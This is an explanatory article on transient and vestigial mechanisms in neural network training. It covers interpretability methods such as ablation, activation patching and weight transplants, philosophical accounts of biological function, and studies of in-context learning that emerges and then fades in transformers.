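# Transient and vestigial mechanisms in neural network training

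## How networks are studied during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by training. During training, a network often builds an internal mechanism that drives its behavior for a time and then fades. Such a mechanism is transient. If part of it remains in the finished network but no longer makes its original contribution, that part is vestigial, roughly as biologists use the word for the human tailbone. Both are studied in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining what happens inside it. Most interpretability research looks at a network only after training has ended, when a transient mechanism may have left little or no trace. To find one, researchers need copies of the network from earlier in training and experiments that show what each part was doing at the time.

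### Weights, steps and checkpoints

The adjustable values are the network's weights, and they start out random. In training, the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. Calculus then yields the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way. For a weight w, a loss L and a small constant η, the learning rate, the simplest version of the step is

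w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Each training step depends on the current weights and batch. Training therefore makes changes that lower the loss now, even if later steps will undo them.

Many training runs add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every affected weight by a small fraction at each step. With a constant λ for its strength, the step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

Decay acts on useful and useless weights alike. A weight that matters to the loss also has a gradient to hold it up, while a weight that has stopped mattering has only the decay acting on it. (Practical training methods rescale the gradient term, but the opposition between the two terms remains.)

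A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Researchers can run it and experiment on it as they would on the finished network. Pythia, a family of open language models built for this kind of research, comes with 154 checkpoints per model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, list these as the random starting network, ten early checkpoints at widening intervals up to step 512, and one checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. An event that begins and ends between two checkpoints leaves no direct record, so Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained model with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the period they were studying.

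The basic procedure is to apply one measurement to a series of checkpoints and plot the results against training time. In its teaching notes, the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, suggests using eight to fifteen checkpoints on a logarithmic scale, which places them closer together early in training.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of its input, and it revises these vectors layer by layer. Researchers call the running set of vectors the residual stream. Each layer contains a group of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both take the stream as input and add their output back into it:

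h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. (The formulas omit layer normalization, a rescaling operation.) The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stream at any depth therefore equals the input vectors plus everything the components have added so far. An experimenter can therefore remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the computation run. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

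Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices, known as query, key, value and output. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by the query matrix and the vectors at the current and earlier positions by the key matrix, then compares the results. For a query q at position t and a key k at position s, the attention weight is

a(t, s) = softmax over s of (q · k / √d)

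where d is the length of the two vectors and softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the output matrix writes the average into the stream. Query and key thus fix where the information comes from, while value and output fix what arrives. An MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. Researchers often find that factual recall depends on MLPs.

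A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be whole heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as single neurons. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the word "mechanistic", the narrowest of which requires a claim about causes. That sense is the one that matters for transient mechanisms, because a head may show a tidy attention pattern that contributes nothing to the output. Researchers can test whether it contributes by changing the head and checking whether the output changes.

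### Three interventions on one small example

In a hypothetical example, a two-layer transformer is trained on lists of people and their drinks. Given the tokens "Ada tea Bo milk Ada", it should continue with "tea". Two attention heads produce this answer. Head P, in the first layer, marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "tea" carries the mark "after Ada". Head H, in the second layer, compares the final "Ada" with these marks, puts most of its attention on "tea", and adds "tea" to the residual stream. The experimenter measures the behavior by subtracting the logit of "milk" from the logit of "tea", which gives +4 in the intact network.

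Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. If setting H's output to zero reduces the difference from +4 to +0.5, most of the network's preference depended on H. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average output over many inputs, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

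An ablation that changes little is harder to interpret. The network might contain a second head that copies "tea" whenever H fails, which would make H look much less important than it is. Researchers have found such backup heads in real language models, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup restores about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains these methods to non-experts, divides the experiment into three runs: one on each of two prompts, and a third on one of the prompts with an activation from the other inserted. In the example, the second prompt could be "Cy tea Bo milk Ada", which omits Ada's drink and gives a difference of about 0. If inserting H's output from the original prompt raises the difference to +3.5, that output was sufficient to restore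 the answer. The reverse patch, from the altered prompt into the original one, tests whether the output was necessary to maintain the answer. Because the two prompts differ by only one name, patching tests the effect of that name alone, whereas ablation disrupts everything the head was contributing, including anything common to both prompts.

The two directions of patching can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two invented circuits. If an answer needs two parts at once, restoring just one doesn't recover the answer, but breaking either one damages it. If either part is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and breaking just one does no damage. A successful restoration also doesn't show that the patched component is the whole mechanism. H's saved output already contains P's effect from the first run, so patching H alone brings back "tea" even though H could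 not have produced it without P. These results hold only for the kind of prompt that the experimenter tried.

The third intervention copies weights from one checkpoint into another. Suppose that the drinks network fails at step 1,000, with a difference of 0, and succeeds at step 10,000. The experimenter copies the four matrices of H from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, changes nothing else, and runs the early network on the prompt. If the difference rises to +3, P was already in place at step 1,000 and the early network lacked only what H learned afterwards. Dahiya and Blondin call this a parameter transplant and distinguish it from an activation graft, which inserts the output that the later network's head computed on the same prompt. Unlike a graft, a transplant tests whether the rest of the early network was ready, because the copied head has to compute its output from that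 network's own activations.

A transplant may fail because P's marks don't exist yet at step 1,000, or because they exist in a form that the later H cannot use. Barez and colleagues point out that representations at different checkpoints may occupy different bases, so the same information can lie along different directions of the stream. Since any foreign weights might shift the output, researchers use transplants of unrelated or randomly chosen heads as a control for a successful transplant. The method also works on larger pieces and on other pairs of networks. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) moved attention weights from just after a sudden improvement to just before it, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped the weights of selected heads between a language model and its further-trained version.

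### Four recurring terms

In-context learning (ICL) means using examples in the input to answer, without changing the weights. The drinks network does this when it answers "tea" because the prompt pairs Ada with tea. Some researchers use the term more broadly for any benefit a language model gets from earlier text. A common score for this broader sense is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative number means a greater benefit from context.

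In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. If Ada had tea in every training list, a network could answer correctly without using the context. A network that used the context would give the same answer to an ordinary test question, so the two strategies are distinguished with a prompt that contradicts the training lists, such as "Ada milk Bo tea Ada". A network that relies on the context will continue with "milk", and one that relies on its weights will continue with "tea".

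An induction head, such as H in the example, is an attention head that finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what followed it. It depends on a previous-token head, such as P, and the two form an induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C, whatever the letters stand for.

In grokking, a network begins to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers usually study it on small, closed tasks such as modular addition, where the network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number. They train the network on some of the possible pairs and hold back the others. For a long time the network answers the training pairs correctly but fails on the held-back pairs, and then its score on those climbs.

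### Where the question came from

*Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay by Naomi Saphra in The Gradient, argues for studying how models develop during training. Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. Saphra notes that Europeans once believed a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a gracious host, a belief that became hard to defend after Darwin studied how such parasites evolve. Saphra saw a similar risk of misinterpretation in accounts of neurons that respond to a single category, or of attention patterns that resemble grammar, because without the training history it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

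Saphra did not consider experiments on the finished model fully conclusive. An intervention may affect only isolated units and miss interactions between features. It also puts the network into a state that did not occur in training, where it may behave erratically even if the altered part did not belong to its main strategy.

Saphra's essay drew on evolution for other ways to explain a feature of a trained network. The feature may be vestigial, meaning that it lost its original function during training, as the tailbone did during evolution. It may have been a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light was for the eye, or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Saphra thought vestigial features were plausible because networks behave so differently early and late in training. Early on, a language model resembles a table of short word sequences, and it learns richer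 linguistic patterns later. But the essay gave no worked example of a vestigial feature.

Saphra's co-authors repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalized differently. The team suspected that training runs became trapped in separate regions. The finished models were equally consistent with one cluster being an earlier stage of the other, made up of models that were learning more slowly. Checkpoints settled the question in favor of separate regions, because models near the center of either cluster became more strongly connected to their own cluster as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better one.

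Saphra therefore proposed that anyone who analyzes a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints to see whether the interpretation still makes sense. Saphra conceded that causal claims need interventions, even when they begin from watching a network train, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics rather than wait for resistance to arise in nature. Saphra also conceded that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see long before anyone knew about evolution, and a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property or that a piece of information is present. The proposal is thus more limited than the essay's title suggests, since it makes history a supplement to experiments on the final network.

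A network's training history can reveal what ablating the finished network misses, Saphra argues in the essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. Suppose an attention head matters early in training, and the network then develops a better method that does not rely on it. By then, other parts of the network may have come to cancel out the head's output. Ablating the head would upset this balance and harm performance, so the experimenter would mistake a vestigial head for an essential one. An experimenter could also make the opposite error, dismissing a trait that does nothing at the end of training but was necessary for reaching the final solution. Saphra therefore classifies evidence by whether it is observational, correlational or causal, and by whether it comes from the finished network or from its development. Intervening during training to prevent a structure from forming, or to make it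 form earlier, provides evidence that is both causal and developmental.

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to understand a network through the sudden changes in its structure during training, using mathematics from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Hoogland named this emphasis on sudden changes as the main difference from Saphra's similar proposal. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed that most studies of circuits still examined a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

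In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that companies that allow some view of a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Researchers who want to study a network's history therefore mostly have to train a small one themselves or use open model families such as Pythia.

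## What makes a mechanism transient or vestigial

A series of checkpoints lets a researcher measure how much a mechanism affects behavior at each point in training. Let B(t) be a score for some behavior at step t, such as the difference between the logits of "tea" and "milk" in the drinks network, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Let B₋M(t) be the same score after the researcher ablates mechanism M. The effect of M at step t is

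E(t) = B(t) − B₋M(t)

M is transient if E(t) is clearly above zero for a stretch of training, then falls to about zero and stays there until the run ends. This classification applies only to the behavior, prompts and ablation method tested. A mechanism that has stopped affecting one behavior may still affect another.

A behavior can outlast the mechanism that produced it. Suppose Ada has tea in every training list. At step 5,000, heads P and H produce the answer "tea" by copying it from the context. By step 50,000, the network answers from associations in its weights, and ablating both heads has no effect. The copying mechanism was transient, even though the network kept answering "tea" throughout.

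A zero effect also doesn't show that the parts are gone. The ductus arteriosus, a fetal blood vessel, is a close parallel. Before birth, when a mammal's lungs are not yet inflated, it carries blood past them into the aorta. *Vestiges of the natural history of development* (Werth, 2014) describes how the vessel withers in the days after birth into a band of tissue called the ligamentum arteriosum. The working vessel corresponds to a transient mechanism, and the band to a vestigial component.

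### Lost contribution and descent

A component is vestigial if it no longer makes the contribution it made to an earlier mechanism and its present form developed from the form it had in that mechanism. A head that looks idle in the finished network is merely unused if it never affected the output.

Occupying the same place as an earlier mechanism isn't enough to count as descending from it. Every attention head exists from step 0, when its weights are random, and training only changes those weights. If later training overwrote H so thoroughly that nothing in its matrices depended on the copying period, H would still be a head in the second layer, but it would contain no vestige. The evidence for descent is a resemblance to the earlier mechanism that later training doesn't account for. For instance, H might still attend to the token after the earlier "Ada", even though no other part of the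 network uses the result.

*A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons of extant mammals* (Senter and Moch, 2015) defines a vestigial structure as one that has lost a major ancestral function and has usually shrunk a great deal. Some biologists require the loss of all function, but Senter and Moch report that most do not. For example, the slender bones on either side of a horse's main foot bone no longer support toes, but they still guide ligaments and anchor muscles.

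In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, the philosopher Griffiths (1993) defines vestiges relative to particular functions. A trait is a vestige relative to function F if, for a sufficiently long time, it has not contributed to survival and reproduction by performing F. It is a vestige outright if this is true of all its past functions. The trait need not have shrunk. Griffiths uses an example from Darwin, who thought that some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack and later did so as a sign of anger. In humans the expression is a vestige relative to attack, but it has been preserved intact because it is useful as a signal.

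This relative definition suits networks because a head can lose one contribution and gain another, which makes it vestigial only relative to the old one. A component is vestigial without qualification if it has lost a contribution and has not gained a new one.

Werth would reserve "vestige" for leftovers of evolution and use "remnant" for leftovers of an individual's development, such as the ligamentum arteriosum. Training resembles development in that a single network changes over time, rather than a series of generations. But an embryo's vessels close on an inherited schedule, whereas gradient descent changes a network in response to its errors, which is more like evolution. Neither comparison fits exactly, so the word "vestige" is somewhat ambiguous when interpretability researchers use it.

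### Neighboring categories

Several other kinds of component look much like vestiges in a finished network. The table gives a test for each kind and an invented variant of the drinks network that would pass it.

| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transient mechanism | Ablating it changes the behavior at some checkpoints, but not at later ones | P and H supply "tea" at step 5,000; stored associations supply it at step 50,000 |
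| Vestigial component | It no longer makes its old contribution, and its present form derives from the time when it did | P still marks each position with the preceding token, but no part uses the marks any longer |
| Retained component | Ablating it damages the same behavior early and late | H copies "tea" at step 5,000 and at step 50,000 |
| Repurposed component | Ablating it late damages a different behavior from the one it damaged early | H has stopped using P's marks, but a newer head uses them to tell drinks from names |
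| Bypassed mechanism | Restoring its link to the output brings the old behavior back without retraining | H still adds "tea" to the residual stream, but a later MLP cancels it |
| By-product | Ablating it does no harm at any checkpoint, and it fails to form if researchers prevent a useful part from forming | P also marks the first name in each list as "after the start", which no part has ever used |
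| Equilibrium residue | Its strength settles above zero and moves to a new level when weight decay changes | H copies at a tenth of its peak strength, which still helps on a few odd lists and so offsets the decay |

These categories can overlap. The parts of a bypassed mechanism no longer contribute, so they count as vestiges on Griffiths's definition. Calling the mechanism "bypassed" adds that the whole would work again if reconnected. Werth describes a similar state in the newborn heart. Before birth, blood crosses between the two upper chambers through an opening called the foramen ovale. Within minutes of birth, pressure usually pushes a flap of tissue over the opening and stops the flow, but the tissue takes days or weeks to fuse, and in up to 30% of adults it never fully does. A network may go through the same two stages, in which later layers cancel a head's output before weight decay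 shrinks the head.

Parts of one mechanism can also end up in different categories. After birth, one section of each umbilical artery keeps supplying the bladder, while the rest becomes a ligament. Similarly, if P gained a new function while H faded, the copying mechanism would leave P as a repurposed head and H as a vestigial one.

An equilibrium residue differs from a vestige in why it persists. The residue still lowers the loss a little, and this small benefit balances the decay. A vestige has no such support, and survives only because nothing has removed it yet. (Some networks that grok keep a residue of their early memorization.)

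By-products are the hardest to tell from vestiges, because the two may differ only in their past. Saphra's essay in The Gradient compares side effects of training to junk DNA, which makes up most of the genome without influencing the body. By-products can also become useful later. In *Exaptation*, the paleontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term for useful features that natural selection did not build for their current use. Some of these features had an earlier use. In a common account of bird evolution, which Gould and Vrba discuss without endorsing, feathers first served as insulation and only later enabled flight. Others began with no use. The open seams in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have these seams too and only have to break out of an egg, so Darwin inferred that the seams came from the laws of growth.

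### Two senses of "function"

People may disagree about whether a component is vestigial because they mean different things by "function". Philosophers of biology have developed two main accounts of function.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. He rejected the assumption that scientists ascribe functions to explain why a part is present. The heart's pumping explains how blood circulates, but it doesn't explain why vertebrates have hearts, because circulation is an effect of the heart rather than its cause. Cummins made the same point about plants. We can deduce from photosynthesis that a plant has chlorophyll, but this doesn't explain why the chlorophyll is there, just as deducing a building's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height.

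On Cummins's account, a part's function depends on which capacity the analyst wants to explain. Griffiths points out that a human body has the capacity to die of a fluke infestation, and relative to that capacity, the liver's function is to house the flukes. Likewise, a piece of dirt stuck in a pipe may function as a one-way valve. Circuit analysis in interpretability follows the same pattern. A researcher chooses a behavior, finds the parts that produce it and describes what each one contributes, without reference to training.

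The other account, which philosophers call etiological, goes back to a 1973 paper by Larry Wright. On this account, a part's function is the past effect that explains why such parts exist. Ancestral livers stored glycogen and secreted bile, and these effects help explain why animals have livers now. Livers can also house flukes, but that does not help explain why animals have them. An etiological theory can therefore distinguish a function from an accident. It also allows a part to keep its function when it fails to perform it, since a broken corkscrew is still for removing corks. Millikan, who also defends this approach, describes its basic plan as looking to an item's history rather than to its present properties or dispositions.

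The two accounts agree about a retained component. H copies drinks now, and training built it up because copying drinks lowered the loss. The accounts disagree when past and present contributions differ, as they do for a vestige. On Cummins's account, a vestigial H has no function in answering the prompt, while on a simple etiological account it still has the function of copying, though it no longer copies. They also disagree about a by-product that has become useful, which has a function on Cummins's account but not on the etiological one.

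Under an etiological theory with no time limit, the human appendix would keep its ancient function forever. To avoid this, Griffiths and, in 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith required the selection to be recent, in what Godfrey-Smith called a "modern history" theory. Griffiths defines the relevant period as one long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, biologists would expect a useless trait to have degenerated noticeably. If selection has not favored a trait for doing F during that period, F is no longer its function, and the trait is a vestige relative to F. With this requirement, the two accounts mostly agree about old vestiges, but they still disagree about parts that stopped contributing only recently.

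In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz objects that many traits with obvious functions may not have undergone recent selection for them. If every member of a population has the same version of a trait, there is no variation for selection to act on. Schwartz would require only that the trait has remained useful. Griffiths had partly allowed for the lack of variation by also counting selection that would have taken place if mutations had not been unusually rare. That does not cover Schwartz's other case, in which selection for a different effect maintains the trait.

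The emphasis on recent history also counts against part of Gould and Vrba's scheme. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) ask why the first selection pressure on a trait should have a special status. The later use of feathers in flight explains why they are so common as much as their earlier use as insulation does. Similarly, a full explanation of a repurposed attention head covers both what formed it and what has preserved it since.

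### What plays the role of selection in gradient descent

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas a training run has only one network. If nothing in training resembles selection, etiological theories of function do not apply to networks, and "what this head is for" is only a figure of speech.

In Griffiths's account of human artifacts, a designer considers several possible designs and builds the one that seems best, so most of the competition is between designs that are never built. A gradient step also compares the current network with hypothetical alternatives, because it moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss without first running the altered network. But a designer can be wrong about the alternatives. Griffiths gives the example of an old racing car's tapered tail, which was based on a false theory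 of drag and never reduced drag. The gradient is computed from the network's actual errors on a batch, so in this respect it is closer to natural selection.

Weight decay gives training a counterpart to the selection that maintains a trait in evolution. With decay, a weight holds steady, on average over many batches, when ∂L/∂w = −λw. For a positive weight, this means that increasing the weight would lower the loss, at a rate that exactly offsets the decay. A weight that no longer affects the loss has no gradient to offset the decay, so it shrinks.

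Griffiths's recent period then corresponds naturally to a stretch of training long enough for weight decay to noticeably shrink an unsupported weight. Contribution F maintains a component if the component's effect through F is what opposed the decay during that stretch. A researcher could test this by removing every example on which F matters from the training data and continuing to train. If the component fades, F had been maintaining it. Without weight decay there is no such period, because an unsupported weight keeps its value unless other learning changes it. Griffiths describes the same situation in biology, where a useless trait can persist for a long time because no genetic variation arises for selection to act on.

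Some philosophers would still not call this selection, because no variant outcompetes a rival. Buller distinguishes strong from weak etiological theories by the role they give selection in defining a function, and prefers the weak kind. A weak theory suits networks better because it can require that a part's past effects helped the part persist, and a single network can meet that condition.

On any of these theories, only past and present effects can explain why a part exists. Gould and Vrba criticized biologists who claimed that DNA contains many repeated stretches because spare copies would give later evolution more flexibility. Likewise, an attention head's usefulness at step 10,000 cannot explain why it forms at step 1,000. It forms because it lowers the loss at the time, because some other useful change produces it as a side effect, or because the random starting weights already favored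 it.

### "What does it do?" and "Why is it there?"

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four questions that biologists can ask about any behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it helps the animal survive, how it develops during the animal's life, and how it evolved. Answers to different questions can all be true. For example, a bird sings because of activity in its brain and also because singing attracts mates.

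Tinbergen's questions can be applied to the repurposed version of P. Its query and key matrices make each position attend to the one before, which answers the question about mechanism. Its present use is to help a newer head tell drinks from names. It developed early in training because H needed its marks to find the right drink. The question about evolution has no exact counterpart in a single run, but if the network started from an earlier model's weights, that model is the closest thing to an ancestor. "P helps to tell drinks from names" and "P is there because it once helped to copy drinks" are both true. The philosopher Allen and the ethologist Bekoff similarly think that Cummins's notion of function and the selection-based notion each have a role in biology.

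People can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Gould and Vrba's main example is the spotted hyena. The female has an enlarged clitoris and a false scrotum that look almost exactly like the male's organs. In 1972 the zoologist Hans Kruuk observed that hyenas inspect these organs when they greet each other, and inferred that the female's had evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that selection favored high levels of androgens, the hormones that produce male traits, because high levels made females large and dominant. The organs would then have been a by-product that hyenas later used in greeting.

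The hormone measurements fit this proposal. In 1979 Racey and Skinner found no difference in androgen levels between male and female spotted hyenas. In the other two hyena species they examined, females had much lower levels than males, and these females neither dominate the males nor have the unusual organs. Gould and Vrba conceded that selection might instead have favored androgens because they produced the organs, with female dominance as a side effect. Kruuk's observation of how hyenas use the organs holds in either case, but it doesn't establish how the organs arose.

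An interpretability researcher would repeat Kruuk's inference if they found that P helps distinguish drinks from names and concluded that training produced P for that purpose. They would make the opposite mistake if they saw in early checkpoints that P helped copy drinks and concluded that it still does.

### Two networks with identical weights

Cummins imagines a sundial that formed by accident when a fragment of an ancient building fell onto a mosaic and stuck there. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, and it works as well as a designed sundial. But the upright piece of a designed sundial is there because it casts a shadow on the dial, whereas the fragment is there because it happened to fall and stick.

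A similar case for neural networks involves two networks, Alpha and Beta, that have the same architecture and exactly the same weights. Alpha learned to copy drinks from the context, using P and H, and later came to rely on stored associations. H faded away, but P still marks each position with the preceding token, to no effect. Beta arrived at the same numbers by another route, in which no head ever used P's marks. Perhaps its random starting weights happened to contain the pattern and training never removed it. The coincidence is fantastically unlikely, but nothing in the mathematics rules it out. (Beta cannot simply be a copy of Alpha's file, because then its P would descend from Alpha's.)

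Alpha and Beta give the same output for every prompt, and every ablation and activation patch has the same result in both. On Cummins's account, their parts therefore have the same functions. But P is a vestige only in Alpha, because Beta's P never made a contribution that it could later lose. Examining the finished weights cannot establish which network contains the vestige.

A network's weights and input therefore determine what it computes, regardless of its history. History can only give evidence of this computation to someone who hasn't tested everything. A researcher who learned that Alpha once copied from context would have a reason to try prompts with unfamiliar names, where copying used to matter most. If Alpha still copied on any of those prompts, Beta would copy on the same ones.

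Earlier training likewise affects further training only through the present state. If Alpha and Beta have the same training state and continue on the same batches in the same order, they will change in the same way. That state includes the weights and, in many training methods, running averages of past gradients.

A network's training history explains why P is there, and this explanation lets a researcher make predictions about other networks. If P is left over from a copying phase, as in Alpha, networks trained the same way from different random starts will probably form it too, and preventing the copying phase should prevent P. If P is an accident of the starting weights, as in Beta, almost none of the new networks should have it. A researcher who has only one network's final weights cannot tell which prediction to make.

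### Parts that only seem idle

To call a component vestigial, a researcher must show that it has lost function, and biologists have long doubted whether anyone can show that a part does nothing. *Rudimentary Organs*, a pamphlet on evolution, quotes Thomas Huxley's remark in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that it is "almost impossible to prove" any structure useless. In 1981 the developmental biologist Steve Scadding argued that because nobody can unambiguously identify functionless organs, vestigial organs provide no special evidence for evolution beyond their resemblance to organs in related species.

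TalkOrigins, an archive that defends evolution against creationism, recounts the exchange that followed. Bruce Naylor replied in 1982 that a vestigial organ need not be useless. The human tailbone has functions, but it does not serve as a tail for balance or grasping. Scadding accused Naylor of redefining the term. TalkOrigins sides with Naylor and adds that biologists can detect the absence of function, because a structure has no function in a given environment if it makes no statistically significant difference to survival or reproduction. This addition is weaker than Naylor's reply, since a study that is too small or covers the wrong environment can miss a difference.

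Ablation is a much better test than any available for whales or horses, since a researcher can remove any part of a network and test what remains on millions of prompts. But the result always has the form "removing this part changes this score by less than ε on these prompts", which cannot show that the part is useless on every possible input. Naylor's reply is that this need not matter, because a claim that P is vestigial relative to copying requires only that P no longer contributes to copying, and the researcher can check this on the prompts where P used to contribute.

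Average loss can hide the effect of a component that acts only on very rare inputs. Suppose a head matters only when a list contains two people named Ada, which happens in one prompt out of 100,000, and ablating the head raises the loss on those prompts by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a list, and it would take about 300,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. If the head has always handled these lists, it is a retained component. If it once handled all lists and now handles only these, it is vestigial relative to ordinary lists and retained for the rare ones. If its strength has settled where this small benefit balances weight decay, it is also an equilibrium residue. Earlier checkpoints can show which kinds of prompt once depended on the head and are therefore worth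 testing.

A backup raises a different problem, because it may do nothing on any prompt while the network is intact. Let H₂ be a head that copies "tea" only when H fails. The intact network gives "tea" a margin of +4, and ablating H₂ leaves this margin unchanged. Ablating H lowers it to +3, and ablating both heads lowers it to +0.5. H₂ therefore looks vestigial when ablated alone, and only the double ablation shows that it can partly compensate for the loss of H.

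Cummins concludes that a part can have a function without being necessary, since a person's left kidney removes waste from the blood even though the right kidney could normally manage without it. But the left kidney works all the time, whereas H₂ contributes to answering the prompt only when H is missing. Whether H₂ has a function in Cummins's sense therefore depends on whether the researcher set out to explain the ordinary capacity to answer the prompt or the capacity to answer it without H.

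If H never failed during training, then acting as a backup never lowered the loss, so H₂ must have some other origin. It might be left over from an earlier copying mechanism that H replaced. It would then be vestigial relative to its old role but still able to act as a backup. Some training methods, however, use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. If dropout was applied to attention heads, H would have failed many times during training, and H₂ could have formed and persisted because it lowered the loss at those steps.

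## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Some real small transformers behave like the drinks network, which first copies from its context and later answers from its weights. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labeled pictures for 500,000 steps. They found that in-context learning (ICL) emerges when the training data shares certain properties with language, such as items that come in bursts. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports runs of up to 50 million steps in the same setting. ICL peaked after the point where the earlier runs had ended, then disappeared.

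### Two ways to label a character

The drawings come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence consists of eight drawings, each followed by its label, and a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight drawings show the same character as the query. Another three show a second character, so the network cannot succeed by repeating the most frequent label.

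Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can answer every training sequence correctly in two ways. It can find a matching drawing in the context and copy its label, or it can learn which label belongs to each character and answer without using a match.

Singh and colleagues used two kinds of test sequence to tell the strategies apart. In the ICL test, the context contains four drawings of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to them at random for each sequence. The associations from training therefore don't help, and guessing between the two labels is right 50% of the time. In the IWL test, the labels are those from training, but the context contains no drawing of the query's character, so there is no correct label to copy. With 1,600 characters, a random guess is right once in 1,600 attempts.

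The standard network had 12 layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers per position, and an image encoder trained along with the rest. Its accuracy on the ICL test rose, then slowly declined until the ability was gone. Accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly during the decline. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that ICL was disappearing.

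Stephanie Chan's team had already seen ICL fade when some training contexts lacked the query's character. The fading is easy to explain in that case, because the network cannot answer such sequences by copying from the context and has to learn another way. In the 2023 experiments, ICL faded even though the network could always solve the task by copying. The network also did not see the same sequences repeatedly, because the drawings can be combined into more than 10²⁷ different ones.

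### What changes the rise and fall

Making the network deeper did not preserve ICL. An 18-layer network reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and the decline was about equally steep at every depth. Wider networks, which have more room in the residual stream, had higher peaks and gentler declines.

The composition of the data mattered more than depth. Going from 10 to 20 drawings per character and adding more characters both raised the peak of ICL, but the extra drawings made the decline steeper, while the extra characters made it gentler. To compare the two kinds of variety, Singh and colleagues built two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings per character, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings per character. They obtained the extra characters by rotating and flipping the originals. ICL was stronger and lasted longer in the dataset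 with more characters, perhaps because each character came up less often and was harder to memorize.

In natural text, a few words are very common and most are rare. The researchers imitated this with a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank x appears with a probability proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1, ICL peaked much later and declined gently. With α = 2, a few characters made up most of the data, and the network relied on its weights without ever developing ICL. Moderate skew postpones the loss of ICL, and if training ends early enough, the network may have both strategies.

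The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss and so pushes weights toward zero, much as weight decay does. At moderate strengths, ICL did not decline during the runs, while the slight IWL ability appeared and then faded. The researchers inferred that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit. Regularization stronger than 0.0001 made ICL transient again, and IWL never developed. The researchers described the loss of ICL as the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

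To make the data slightly more like language, the team built eight datasets that replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models, grouped by similarity into 3,200 classes of five. One random starting point never led to ICL. Whenever ICL emerged, it later faded, and it peaked lower and faded after fewer steps than with the drawings.

### Signs of competition

ICL declined more gently in wider networks, which suggested that the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream. To check whether wider networks were simply better at ICL, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL, so the gentler decline probably comes from less interference between the strategies.

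In another experiment, the researchers applied weight decay to one kind of layer at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it to the attention layers, but faded less when they applied it to the MLPs or the image encoder. Since stored associations often depend on MLPs, limiting what the network stores in its weights seems to help preserve ICL. This evidence for competition is indirect, because none of these experiments identified which parts of the network the strategies were competing for.

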